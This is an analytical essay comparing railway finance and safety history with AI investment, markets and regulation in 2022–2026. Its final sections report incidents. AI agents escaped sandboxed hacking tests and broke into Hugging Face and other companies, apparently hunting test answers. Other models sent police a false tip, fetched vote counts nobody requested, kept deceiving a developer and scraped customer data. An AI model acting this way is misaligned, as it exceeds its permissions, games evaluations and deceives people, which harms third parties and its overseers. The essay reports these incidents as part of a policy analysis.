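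These results don't show that indebted railroads had more accidents. Deaths per billion hours worked among all railroad employees fell from 249 in 1930 to 210 in 1940, despite the maintenance cuts. Railroads may have been able to postpone maintenance for a few years without much danger, and lighter traffic in the worst years would also have reduced the risk.

### Two studies that disagree about debt

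Golbe and Randall Filer later studied companies in thirteen industries, including steel, paper and cars. Their paper, *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, measures danger by the number of serious violations that federal safety inspectors found. *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013) uses injuries instead. Both studies found that companies with more money coming in were safer, but they reached opposite conclusions about debt.

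| | Golbe and Filer | Cohn and Wardlaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 1972–87 | 2002–09 |
| Data | 5,492 inspections of 793 plants | 44,244 annual records from 26,451 workplaces |
| Measure of danger | Serious safety violations | Injuries, allowing for hours worked |
| More profit or cash | Fewer violations | Fewer injuries |
| More debt | Fewer violations, mainly at less profitable companies | More injuries |

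Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a typical workplace with about 14 injuries a year would have about two more if its owner's debts rose from 19 to 54 per cent of assets. In a simple comparison, debt seemed to make little difference until it reached about 35 per cent of assets. The link between debt and injuries was stronger in industries with a lot of physical equipment, where one would expect safety spending to matter most.

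They then looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress temporarily cut the tax on profits that American companies brought home from abroad, and injuries fell at companies with such profits. When oil prices rose, injuries fell at the non-oil workplaces of companies that also produced oil. In both cases, the effect was concentrated in companies with more debt. In the financial crisis, injuries rose at companies that happened to have large debts falling due just after it began. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, because bad management can't explain when a tax law changed or when oil prices rose.

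The different measures may explain part of the disagreement about debt. Federal rules often specified equipment, such as a guard on a machine, and lenders can check equipment more easily than training or supervision. An indebted company might therefore comply with more of the rules without having fewer injuries. Golbe and Filer raise this possibility.

The statistical methods also differ. Golbe and Filer found more violations at the plants of indebted companies, but fewer once they allowed for lasting differences between plants, such as age. Their method assumes that these differences are unrelated to the owner's debt, but their own results suggest otherwise. Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself in other years, which doesn't require that assumption. They also measured actual harm to workers, so their finding on debt seems more reliable. But it covers publicly traded companies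 in the 2000s, and nineteenth-century railroads owed far more in proportion to their assets.

Results from other industries vary. Golbe and Filer mention one study that found little connection between airlines' profits and safety, another that found more accidents at less profitable airlines, and a third that found no effect of finances on the safety of nuclear plants. A shortage of money may matter less where regulators supervise companies very closely, as they do in both industries.

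### What an accident costs shareholders

If accidents did lasting damage to share prices, shareholders would have a strong reason to demand safety. Walker, Pukthuanthong and Barabanov (2006), in *On the Stock Market's Reaction to Major Railroad Accidents*, studied 26 accidents on American and Canadian railroads between 1993 and 2003. They used the way each company's share price normally moved with the market to estimate how it would have moved without the accident.

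Over the first two trading days, shares fell by an average of 1.48 per cent more than expected. They recovered almost completely within two weeks. The initial fall was bigger when investors could expect large claims. It averaged 3.26 per cent after spills of hazardous material and 2.77 per cent after accidents that injured more than fifty people. Reckless behaviour by staff also seemed to make the fall bigger, but only five of the accidents involved it.

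A fall of 1.48 per cent is $148 million for a railroad worth $10 billion. The 26 accidents together did about $109 million of property damage, so investors may have overreacted at first. The recovery suggests that an ordinary accident costs shareholders too little to make them insist on much more safety. It doesn't show that accidents cost nothing, because insurers may have paid most of the claims, and a few million dollars is hard to detect in the share price of a company that size. A loss that is trivial for a large company could also ruin a small one.

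### Safety after deregulation

The Staggers Act of 1980 let American railroads set most of their own rates and made it easier to close unprofitable lines. Ellig and McLaughlin, in *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, report that accidents on the major freight railroads fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013, even though the railroads ran twice as many miles. They attribute about 89 per cent of the fall in the accident rate to the Act, because it let railroads earn enough to maintain their track and equipment. They think safety regulation helped mostly before 1980, when strict rate controls had weakened the railroads' own incentives to be safe.

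The 89 per cent figure is probably too precise. It relies on a measure of regulation that counts words such as "must" and "prohibited" in federal rules, which treats a vital rule about brakes much like a trivial one and doesn't measure how strictly inspectors enforced either. The Act's effect is also difficult to separate from everything else that changed around 1980. In 1976, for example, the federal government took over the bankrupt Penn Central and several other eastern railroads and spent billions of dollars rebuilding them, so public money paid for some of the recovery.

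Railroads also did less shunting. Savage reports that it fell from about 30 per cent of train mileage in the mid-1970s to 13 per cent in the mid-1990s, partly because more trains carried a single cargo from end to end. If shunting caused 60 per cent of collisions and derailments, this decline would have cut the accident rate by about a third. The rate actually fell by about three-quarters between the late 1970s and 1996, so better track and equipment probably also mattered a good deal.

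Deregulation is therefore reasonable evidence that keeping railroads short of revenue had made them dangerous, which supports part of Martin's complaint about the Interstate Commerce Commission, but it is much weaker evidence against safety rules. Healthy profits don't guarantee safety either. In the mid-1990s the Union Pacific bought two other railroads and grew by 80 per cent. Savage says it then cut dispatchers and supervisors, partly to show shareholders that the purchases had paid off. Accidents and delays increased until customers and the government demanded changes. The Union Pacific wasn't close to bankruptcy, so in this case the pressure came from investors' expectations.

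### Were state railways safer?

None of these studies compares state-owned railways with private ones, although that would be the most direct test of whether private finance made railways dangerous. Savage notes that casualties around 1900 were much higher in the United States than on comparable railways in Europe, but the European railways include Britain's, which were also private and were much safer than American ones.

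Accident rates from Prussia or Belgium wouldn't settle the matter by themselves either. Countries counted injuries differently, and Belgium's lines were short and busy, while many American ones were long and carried very little traffic. A Prussian law of 1838 also made railways liable for many injuries without proof of negligence, and from the 1880s Germany had compulsory accident insurance for workers. If Prussian state railways were safer than American private ones, the reason might be state ownership or the higher price they paid for an accident.

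Comparing Prussian lines before and after the state bought them, from 1879 onwards, would be fairer because the country and the routes stayed the same. The comparison would still have to allow for better brakes and signals and for the new insurance. Without such figures, there is no good evidence that state ownership made railways safer or more dangerous.

### Speculation, scarce capital or cheap accidents?

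The evidence that speculation itself caused accidents is the weakest. Savage blames the wrecks of the 1850s on sharp curves, weak wooden bridges and poor track, built by companies with too little capital that were hurrying to collect land grants. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't separate the effects of haste, lack of money and the terms of public aid. A proper test would compare accident rates on lines built in boom years with those on similar lines built in quieter years, but none of the studies here does that. Speculation probably did more harm later, when overbuilding left companies with heavy debts and too little traffic to pay for both interest and repairs.

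The evidence that scarce capital can make railroads less safe is stronger. Railroads short of money cut track maintenance in the 1930s and had more accidents in the 1960s, and modern injury data suggest that a lack of cash can cause harm. But the shortage didn't always come from investors, since competition from trucks and government control of rates were both partly to blame in the 1960s.

The most convincing explanation of why American railroads spent so little on protecting workers before 1908 is that accidents cost them little. Even a rich railroad had little financial reason to spend $1,000 to prevent a death that would cost it $200. Low accident costs don't explain the whole safety gap between America and Britain, because British courts also applied the fellow-servant rule, which Parliament only partly relaxed in 1880, and British railways were already much safer by 1889. America's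 thin traffic and expensive labour explain some of the rest.

Raising the price of an accident also does little to deter a company that is nearly bankrupt. In the example of the shareholders with $500,000 at stake, doubling the cost of the accident from $3 million to $6 million wouldn't change their decision, because they would still lose only $500,000. For companies that can't afford to pay damages, an inspector who can take unsafe equipment out of service may do more good.

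## 2022–2026: how frontier AI is financed, compared with railways

In 2026 four American technology companies planned to spend the equivalent of about 2.4 per cent of American GDP, mostly on data centres for AI. The country spent about the same share on railroads in an average year between 1865 and 1890. The companies can pay for much of this from the profits of their older businesses, which a new railroad did not have. But they are relying more on borrowing than before, and the chips they are buying will be out of date much sooner than a railway line.

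### How large is the boom?

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) uses the example of a campus for training AI models that might draw 200 megawatts, as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The buildings cost about $2.2 billion, the power connections $0.4 billion, and the chips and other computing equipment $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. Developers' plans could add as much as 200 gigawatts of capacity in the United States between 2026 and 2032, equivalent to a thousand such campuses, which would cost $8.2 trillion. He spreads this cost over eight years, assumes that GDP grows by 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, and compares the result with earlier building booms.

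| American building boom | Period | Average investment a year, as a share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI data centres | 2025–2032 | 2.8% (mostly forecast) |

The AI figure is much less certain than the others because most of the 200 gigawatts exists only as plans. The United States has about 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and another 36 under construction. British companies in the 1840s built a little over half of the railway mileage that Parliament authorised. If the same share of the planned data centres were built, the average would be about 1.5 per cent of GDP. On the other hand, he divides seven years of building by eight, which lowers the average. Over seven years, the full plans would come to about 3.1 per cent.

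An article from Columbia Business School, where he teaches, mistakenly describes 2.8 per cent as larger than the railroad boom at its peak, but both his figures are averages. Ahamed puts the American peak at nearly 5 per cent of GDP, and the investor Tunguz puts it at 6 per cent, in 1870 (*Just how much are we spending on AI?*). British railway investment reached about 7 per cent in 1847. In August 2025 the analyst Paul Kedrosky estimated that spending on AI data centres, as a share of GDP, was about a fifth of the railroads' peak, though rising quickly (Fortune, 2025).

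It has risen a good deal since. In testimony to a Senate committee, West (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71 per cent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year. By late November their plans totalled more than $760 billion, according to the investor newsletter Fat Tail Daily. The 2.4 per cent figure is based on that total, which includes some spending abroad and some that has little to do with AI, but leaves out every other company building data centres. Official statistics don't record AI investment separately either. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates it by adding together spending on data-centre construction, spending on networking equipment and whatever Americans spend on computers above the previous trend.

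### Profits, loans and leases

The main hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. They used to pay for most of their data centres from their own cash flow, but *Financing the AI boom* (2026), by the Bank for International Settlements economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, describes a shift to debt. Morgan Stanley expects the hyperscalers' extra computing to require $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with more than half coming from outside investors. It expects about 60 per cent of the total to be equity, which is money from owners, and 40 per cent to be debt. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money without being banks, would provide about $800 billion of the debt.

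The AI boom therefore depends less on debt than American railroad building did in the 1870s and 1880s, when bonds paid for more than three-quarters of it. But the hyperscalers put most of their own money into chips, while outside lenders finance the buildings and power supply, where Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that loans often cover 70 to 80 per cent of the cost. A few large deals account for much of the lending. S&P Global (2026) estimates that lenders committed $121.91 billion to American data-centre property in 2025, with an average loan of $1.2 billion and a median of $40 million.

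In the most striking example, Meta sold 80 per cent of its Hyperion data centre project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, about 90 per cent of the project's cost. Meta will rent the whole site from 2029 under five successive four-year leases. It can leave at the end of any of them, but if the site then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference.

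American accounting rules let Meta leave both the future rent and this guarantee off its balance sheet, although it can avoid paying both only if the site holds its value. The arrangement will probably add more than $5 billion in interest, which Meta will pay through its rent. In return, Meta looks more like a software company with few debts, and investors pay more for its shares. The hyperscalers have promised about $970 billion in rent, of which $660 billion doesn't appear on their balance sheets. This rent is a fixed charge, like a railroad's rent for leased track, but investors who look only at reported debt will miss much of it.

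OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so they can't easily borrow on this scale. They rent computing from the hyperscalers, including Microsoft, which has put billions into OpenAI, and Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic. A railroad had many customers, most of whom owned no part of it, whereas a data centre may have a single tenant. That tenant's ability to pay could then depend on a few AI developers, which in turn depend on its investment. Trouble at one of these companies could quickly spread to the others.

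Frontier AI seems to receive less public aid than the railroads did. State and local governments help mainly by exempting data-centre equipment from sales tax, whereas American governments may have paid for two-fifths or more of railroad construction up to 1870.

### Markets in December 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to sell its shares on a stock exchange. It raised $93.5 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Investors in the offering paid $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November. The price fell below $83 on 24 November and reached $73.85 the next day.

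The shares recovered just as quickly, reaching a record $122.18 on 3 December and valuing Anthropic at about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Fat Tail Daily's statement that Anthropic trades below its offer price is therefore out of date.

Unlike the British investors who put down £5 on a £50 share, Anthropic's shareholders paid in full, so the company can't demand more from them if the price falls. But the price is justified only if the company grows enormously. On 24 November it was valued at $1.5 trillion, about 40 times its sales over the previous year, which implies sales of about $37 billion. For shareholders to earn 8 per cent a year on that value, the company would eventually need annual profits of $120 billion, more than three times those sales.

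Chip makers' shares have done worse. On 25 November the main American index of chip shares closed about 24 per cent below its 29 October level, according to AskTraders' *Qualcomm Gains as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Recovers Most of Drop*. The index rose 3.9 per cent on 3 December, but Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was still 37 per cent below its October peak, according to NDTV Profit's *Wall Street Highlights*. Nvidia's fall is a poor guide to demand for AI, because the company has other problems. Senators were questioning its chief executive about chips that had reached China, and a credit rating agency had warned of a possible downgrade over how the company was run.

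American shares as a whole had recovered part of their November losses and were 8 per cent higher than at the start of the year. They cost about 17 times expected earnings, the lowest multiple since 2023, according to CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed after US senators grill Nvidia CEO*. There has not yet been a fall comparable to that of British railway shares, which lost 64 per cent of their value between 1845 and 1849.

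OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but doesn't plan one before 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. The German investor page *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year in late November, only slightly above its rate two months earlier and almost 20 per cent below its target for the quarter. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 5 per cent in overnight trading after the report.

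### What a bust would leave behind

When American railroads failed, the track stayed in place and trains kept running on it. Data centres would also remain if their owners failed, but most of the money spent on them goes on equipment that loses its value quickly. If demand collapsed and new assets stood idle for three years, track with a 40-year life would keep 92.5 per cent of its value and chips with a four-year life would keep 25 per cent, assuming each loses the same amount of value every year.

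This exaggerates the difference between a railway and a data centre, because about a third of the campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's example is buildings and power connections, which are assumed to last 40 years in the table below.

| Life of the computing equipment | Its value after three years | Value of the whole $8.2 billion campus after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 0% | 29% |
| 4 years | 25% | 46% |
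| 6 years | 50% | 63% |

How long the chips last therefore matters, and people disagree about it. Kshirsagar gives them one to three years, because better chips appear so often and constant heavy use wears them out. He expects that a data centre full of two-year-old chips would be nearly worthless in a bust. The hyperscalers have generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. A longer life raises the profits they report. For example, writing off $5.6 billion of equipment over six years instead of four adds about $470 million to annual profit. This gives them a reason to prefer a longer life, though a six-year estimate may still be honest.

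Both could be partly right, because they measure different things. A three-year-old chip may be useless for training the best model in the world but still good enough to run an older model for an insurance office. Its owner will keep it running as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. In a bust, fewer new chips would compete with it, so it might stay useful longer than in a boom.

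The buildings may also have shorter useful lives than the table assumes. A rack of ordinary servers uses 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of current AI chips uses 80 to 120 or more and needs liquid cooling. If later chips need still more power, owners may have to spend heavily to refit buildings only a few years old. The table's 40-year figure for track is also too long for rails and wooden sleepers, which needed replacing much sooner, although embankments and cuttings could last for generations.

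*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a more hopeful model of investor optimism. The economy falls back to where it was if the optimism ends too early. If it lasts until the country has built enough capital, share prices fall but the capital stays, and workers end up with higher wages. Railroads fit the second case well, but AI fits it less well because much of its capital would soon be obsolete unless somebody kept buying chips after the crash.

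### Could AI companies keep what railroads gave away?

Railroad investors received only a small part of the benefit that railroads created. Kshirsagar thinks AI companies may keep a much larger share of the benefit from AI, for three reasons. They charge by use, and no regulator limits their prices. They can tell what customers do with AI from the number and kind of requests, whereas a railroad couldn't observe a farm's work in this way. They can also enter their customers' markets. Microsoft and Google, for example, already sell office software that competes with products built on their models. He argues that Netflix could rent Amazon's computers and still run its own program on them, but a business built on another company's AI model depends on that company for its product's reasoning as well.

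The argument about prices is the weakest of the three. Suppose that two law firms each spend $1,000 on the same model, which saves one of them $3,000 of work and the other $20,000. At a uniform price, the AI company collects $1,000 from each, and the second firm keeps $19,000 of the benefit. The company could get more of that benefit only by charging the second firm a higher price that rivals couldn't undercut. Railroads charged higher prices to towns with only one line, long before a federal regulator could set their rates. They still received no more than about a fifth of the benefit, so freedom from regulation evidently wasn't enough where they had to compete.

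Railroads knew who was shipping what, how much and where, but AI companies know much more about their customers. Kshirsagar says this knowledge could help AI companies find promising products and copy them. He gives no example of a company using customers' requests this way, and a large customer might insist on a contract that forbids it.

Railroads did enter some of their customers' markets. Several eastern railroads owned coal mines that competed with the independent mines on their lines, though he is right that railroads didn't take over farming. He believes regulators stopped railroads from extending their power in this way, but the 1906 ban on carrying their own goods was easy to avoid. This history contradicts part of his contrast between railroads and AI but makes his warning about AI more plausible. Mining suited the railroads because it was a large business concentrated in a few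 places, whereas farming was scattered across millions of small owners. By that reasoning, firms that sell coding tools or writing assistants resemble the independent mines, because AI companies can easily offer the same products, while hospitals and factories that use AI are more like farms.

Open-weight models could weaken AI companies' hold over all of these customers. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and developers such as DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot AI publish theirs so that anyone can download and run the model. Anthropic has warned investors that such competition could push down its prices. In July OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by 80 per cent, bringing it into line with Chinese competitors' prices, according to Fat Tail Daily. Weights also don't wear out, so published models might be the most durable thing a bust would leave behind. Kshirsagar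 accepts this and wants governments to support open-weight models.

But anyone who runs an open-weight model still needs chips. If a customer pays $10 to use a closed model and $4 of that covers computing, switching to a free model saves the customer at most $6. The developer of the closed model loses the whole $10, while the data-centre owner can still collect the $4. Open-weight models are therefore a bigger threat to Anthropic and OpenAI than to Amazon or Microsoft. This supports Kshirsagar's view that the data-centre owners are in the stronger position, although Anthropic depends on them less for money than when he wrote, because of its share sale.

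### Is a bust likely?

The best evidence against a bust is that AI data centres appear to pay for themselves quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) compares the cost of a rack of Nvidia chips with what it earns at current rental prices, and estimates that the rack pays for itself in about a year, with a considerable margin for error. If so, even chips that last only three years are a good investment.

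However, this estimate uses on-demand prices, which customers pay when they rent without a long contract, and these prices can fall fast when there is spare capacity. Suppose a rack costs $100, earns $120 a year and costs $20 a year to run, so it pays for itself in one year. If the rental price halves, the rack earns $60 a year, has $40 left after running costs and takes two and a half years to pay for itself. If the price halves again, it has $10 left and takes ten years, far longer than the chips will last. The owner would keep renting it out, because $10 is better than nothing, just as Hadley's railroad kept carrying freight at 11 cents a ton.

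The whole industry also seems unlikely to recover its costs in a year. To do so, the four largest spenders would need their 2026 investment to bring in more than $700 billion a year after running costs, and OpenAI and Anthropic together have sales of less than $100 billion. Covering depreciation and earning 8 per cent on the investment would require about $190 billion a year, if two-thirds of $760 billion goes on equipment that lasts four years and the rest on buildings that last forty. The hyperscalers also sell AI services directly and use AI to improve their advertising, so they don't depend entirely on OpenAI and Anthropic. But they will need large new revenues, and they plan to invest even more in 2027.

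This resembles Odlyzko's calculation for the British railways of the 1840s, but it is less certain for AI because AI sales could grow much faster than railway traffic did. The price cuts might increase sales revenue if cheaper AI attracts enough new customers.

A bust could also start with the lenders. European lenders had pulled back from American railroads before the panic of 1873, which Ahamed, in Fortune (2026), blames on the railroads' reputation for political scandal as well as the Franco-Prussian War. Neither had much to do with railroad traffic. AI companies that count on borrowing more each year face the same risk. In early December 2026, traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates within days and probably again in January.

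Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to say that AI investment threatens the financial system. But he told Columbia Business School that in building booms "we get overexcited and accrue too much debt" and many investments then fail. Given this history, a fall in share prices seems quite likely, though its timing is unpredictable. Widespread bankruptcy is less likely than it was among railroads, because Google or Microsoft could lose a great deal on AI and still pay its debts with income from its other businesses. Companies without such income are most at risk, including the independent AI developers and the data-centre owners who borrowed to build for them.

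The damage might extend beyond investors. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that AI investment accounted for essentially all American economic growth in the last quarter of 2025. That probably overstates the investment's importance to the economy, since the country imports much of the equipment, but a sudden halt would still put many people out of work.

### What a boom or a bust could do to safety

None of this financial evidence measures what AI companies spend on safety, so the effects of financing on safety have to be inferred from railroads and other industries. A developer that ran short of money would still owe rent for its computing, but it could more easily cut the testing of new models, security against theft, or research into keeping AI under control. Railroads that were short of money similarly cut track maintenance. The danger would probably be greatest at independent developers, which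 can't draw on profits from advertising or office software.

A bust could also make AI safer by slowing its development. With less money for chips, companies would train fewer new models and have more time to study the ones they had. That would help most if the main danger comes from new, more capable models, and less if it comes from models already in use, which companies would have less money to monitor.

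If an AI developer went bankrupt, whoever bought its models might earn more by removing their safety restrictions, and creditors would have little reason to turn down the highest bid. Railroad bankruptcies didn't raise this problem, because whoever took over a bankrupt line had to keep the track in reasonable order to earn anything from it.

If the boom continues, companies will find it easier to pay for safety work, but their investors may not want them to delay a product for it. Anthropic's filing for its share sale described "existential risks to humanity", and investors still offered to buy more than $500 billion of its shares. A company worth $1.6 trillion has a lot to lose from an accident, so its owners have more reason to be careful than the owners of a nearly bankrupt railroad did. But because of limited liability, other people would bear more than four-fifths of the cost of a $10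 trillion disaster. A company that misses its sales target, as OpenAI reportedly has, also has a reason to release its next model sooner, even if it hasn't finished testing it.

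## 2022–2026: whether AI can be regulated after the harm, as railways were

In June 2026 the legal scholar Frazier argued that the United States should regulate AI through the same steps, in the same order, as it regulated steamboats and railroads. Companies would first develop the technology and get people using it. Regulators would then identify specific harms and try narrow remedies, and Congress would extend the remedies that worked to the whole country. He allows these stages to overlap, but he doesn't want rules made before there is evidence of the harm they are meant to prevent.

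### The case for trying it first

Much of Frazier's argument is about the benefits that early rules might have prevented. Companies built most of the American railroad network before Congress passed its first railroad safety law in 1893. Frazier doesn't estimate what that was worth, but Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that stopping construction in 1870 would have reduced the country's production in 1890 by 9.9 per cent. No plausible safety law would have stopped construction, but one that slowed it could still have been expensive.

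Early rules can also lead to deaths. Frazier imagines Congress requiring quarterly inspections of every steamboat. The rule would have meant fewer boats and higher fares, and some passengers would have travelled by horse, which was dangerous too. Chicago in 1916 had 16.9 horse-related deaths for every 10,000 horse-drawn vehicles. He concludes that nobody can know whether stricter rules would have left people better off. A rule that delayed a medical AI tool could similarly do unseen harm to patients who went without it.

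Waiting also helps lawmakers write better-targeted rules. By 1893 the railroads' car builders had tested 42 couplers and settled on one type, and federal statistics showed how many trainmen were dying. If Congress had chosen a coupler in 1875, it might easily have picked a bad one. Frazier thinks the Safety Appliance Act succeeded because it dealt with a single proven hazard. He wants AI laws to be just as narrow, and to expire unless legislators renew them, so that mistakes don't last.

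He concedes that the history was often unimpressive. State railroad commissions investigated and reported, but they lacked technical expertise and couldn't follow trains across state lines. Congress was slow to act on steamboats, which led to what he calls a "sizable, avoidable death count". He gives no such count for railroads, although trainmen were dying while Congress waited. At the upper estimate given earlier, 340 to 450 deaths for each year of delay, between 4,400 and 5,900 people died because of the 13 years between the choice of a standard coupler in 1887 and the law taking full effect in 1900. The true number was probably much lower, because fitting a million cars would have taken years under any law.

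### Why waiting was possible

Several features of railway accidents limited the harm from delaying regulation. Each accident was small relative to the country. Coupling accidents killed men one at a time, and even the Armagh collision killed about 80 people. Governments could count the casualties, although America didn't do so nationally until about sixty years after its first lines opened. Engineers also had working remedies long before laws required them. Not all of AI's hazards share these features.

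| Hazard | Does the harm come in small pieces? | Can anyone count it? | Is there a proven remedy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coupling railroad cars | Yes, usually one man at a time | Yes, nationally from 1889 | Yes, well before the law |
| Harm to people who use chatbots | Mostly | With difficulty, because the cause is often unclear | Partly |
| AI acting outside its instructions | So far | Partly, but companies hold most of the records | For badly isolated tests, yes; for the behaviour itself, no |
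| Cyber attacks using AI | Often, but one attack can have many victims | Partly, through existing laws on data breaches | For many known weaknesses |
| Biological attacks using AI | Perhaps not | There are no publicly known attacks to count | Only partial ones |

Harm to people who use chatbots is the closest match to railway accidents. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging that ChatGPT had put children at risk and that the company hadn't made the dangers clear, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The alleged harm was to individual users, and a court can examine the evidence for it.

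This is also the only kind of AI harm Frazier discusses in detail. He criticises state bills on AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. Connecticut, for example, considered banning minors from companions that put agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy or safety. He objects that the evidence linking chatbots to poor mental health is much weaker than the evidence linking boilers to explosions.

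He has a point. The cause of a brakeman's crushed hand was obvious, but lonely teenagers may be more likely to use a companion chatbot, so a high rate of depression among users wouldn't show that the chatbot caused it. Researchers would have to compare similar teenagers who did and didn't use one. They could do that within a few years, and states could then change their laws. His approach seems reasonable for this kind of harm, as long as somebody collects the evidence. But he doesn't address catastrophic misuse or AI that escapes its developer's control, the hazards for which waiting looks most dangerous.

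### The accidents of 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software and often the internet, without a person directing each step. In 2026 agents repeatedly did things nobody had asked them to do. These incidents test whether small warnings come before large disasters in AI, as they did on the railways.

The best-known accident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test ran in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the outside world, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. There were roughly 700 agents, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. They were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, and the company's investigators think the agents were looking for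 the answers to the test. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Other companies then disclosed their own accidents. The table draws mainly on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), and its last row draws on Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control*.

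| Made public | Developer | What happened | Known harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Models broke into three organisations during security tests | Unauthorised access; Anthropic didn't name the organisations |
| 5 August | Meta | A model broke into another company during a security test | It changed some of the company's internal systems |
| 18 September | Google | A model broke into three companies in May during a security test | Unauthorised access |
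| 24 September | OpenAI | An agent entered an Australian health-statistics portal on 18 June | No access to personal information |
| 9 October | Anthropic | A model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July | None known; the police website treated it as spam |
| 25 October | Anthropic | A model retrieved Georgia vote counts that nobody had asked it to get | It obtained totals only and altered nothing |

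During tests by Anthropic, Meta and Google, models that had been told to attack a simulated target broke into real ones. The companies traced the break-ins to a set-up mistake that had left the models connected to the internet.

Accidents have continued since then, including outside the large developers. On 25 October an agent that a security researcher was testing got into the systems of WorkOS, an American software company, and began taking customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers. An employee noticed five days later, after the agent had finished. The researcher came forward, said it was an accident and told the company he had deleted the data, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). A regulator could watch a handful of frontier developers fairly closely, but watching everybody who runs an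 agent would be much harder.

### Were these useful warnings?

None of these accidents is known to have injured anyone, and they have given the developers a great deal to learn from, which supports Frazier. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and said it was isolating its tests better. Anthropic has reported that one unreleased model broke off an attack when it recognised that its target was real, though the company wants more tests before drawing conclusions. In a test in the summer, by contrast, its Mythos 5 model had kept trying to deceive a software developer even after Anthropic told it that it was dealing with real people.

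But a warning is useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI has conceded that signs in the weeks before the July attack could have prompted an earlier response. California, which sued the company on 16 November, alleges that another agent escaped on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The state says OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. The Great Northern Railway of Ireland ignored a warning about its brakes for eleven years, until the Armagh collision. OpenAI reacted far more quickly, although its first repairs evidently weren't enough.

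The accidents also provide little evidence about other dangers. Many of them happened in hacking tests, where the developers had told the models to attack something and, in OpenAI's case, had reduced the usual safeguards. These accidents are good evidence that companies need to isolate such tests, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would behave in ordinary use, and they can't show whether a criminal's misuse of a model would start small.

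### Who is counting?

Frazier warns that policy built on data from the industry tends to repeat the industry's distortions. Most of what the public knows about AI accidents comes from the companies that caused them. California claims that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of its agents, but had publicly reported only 27. No court has tested this claim, and even if true, it doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

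Other totals differ enormously. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. By the end of October, the security company Manifold had found only 59 publicly reported cases of agents doing unintended harm, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. These figures presumably count different kinds of incident, which can range from a blocked attempt to open a forbidden website to a much more serious break-in. American railroad statistics became useful only when every company had to report the same kinds of casualty.

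Manifold also found that a median of 70 days passed between an agent's first harmful action and its public disclosure. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and only 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. After the Armagh accident, by contrast, a government inspector with no stake in the railway took less than a month to publish what had failed and which equipment would have prevented the accident.

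Even a good count of accidents needs to be compared with the number of times an accident could have happened. A railway's collision rate would be misleadingly low if it included trains that never left the depot. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. Most of those runs may have had no route to the internet, so the rate among runs that could have gone wrong might be far higher.

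Existing laws provide some independent figures. Townsend (2026) writes in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that Spain's data protection agency received its first report of a breach by an AI agent in September. The duty to report applies whether a person or an agent carried out the breach. But these laws cover personal data, so they wouldn't require a report if an agent broke into a system and read only public statistics.

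### Harms too rare to count

Ordinary cyber crime gives regulators and companies plenty of chances to learn. On 30 October Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, said that an outsider using AI agents had taken customers' names and email addresses (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*). Companies have dealt with thefts like this for years and know how to prevent many of them. But a flaw in widely used software could expose thousands of organisations at once, perhaps before anyone had repaired it.

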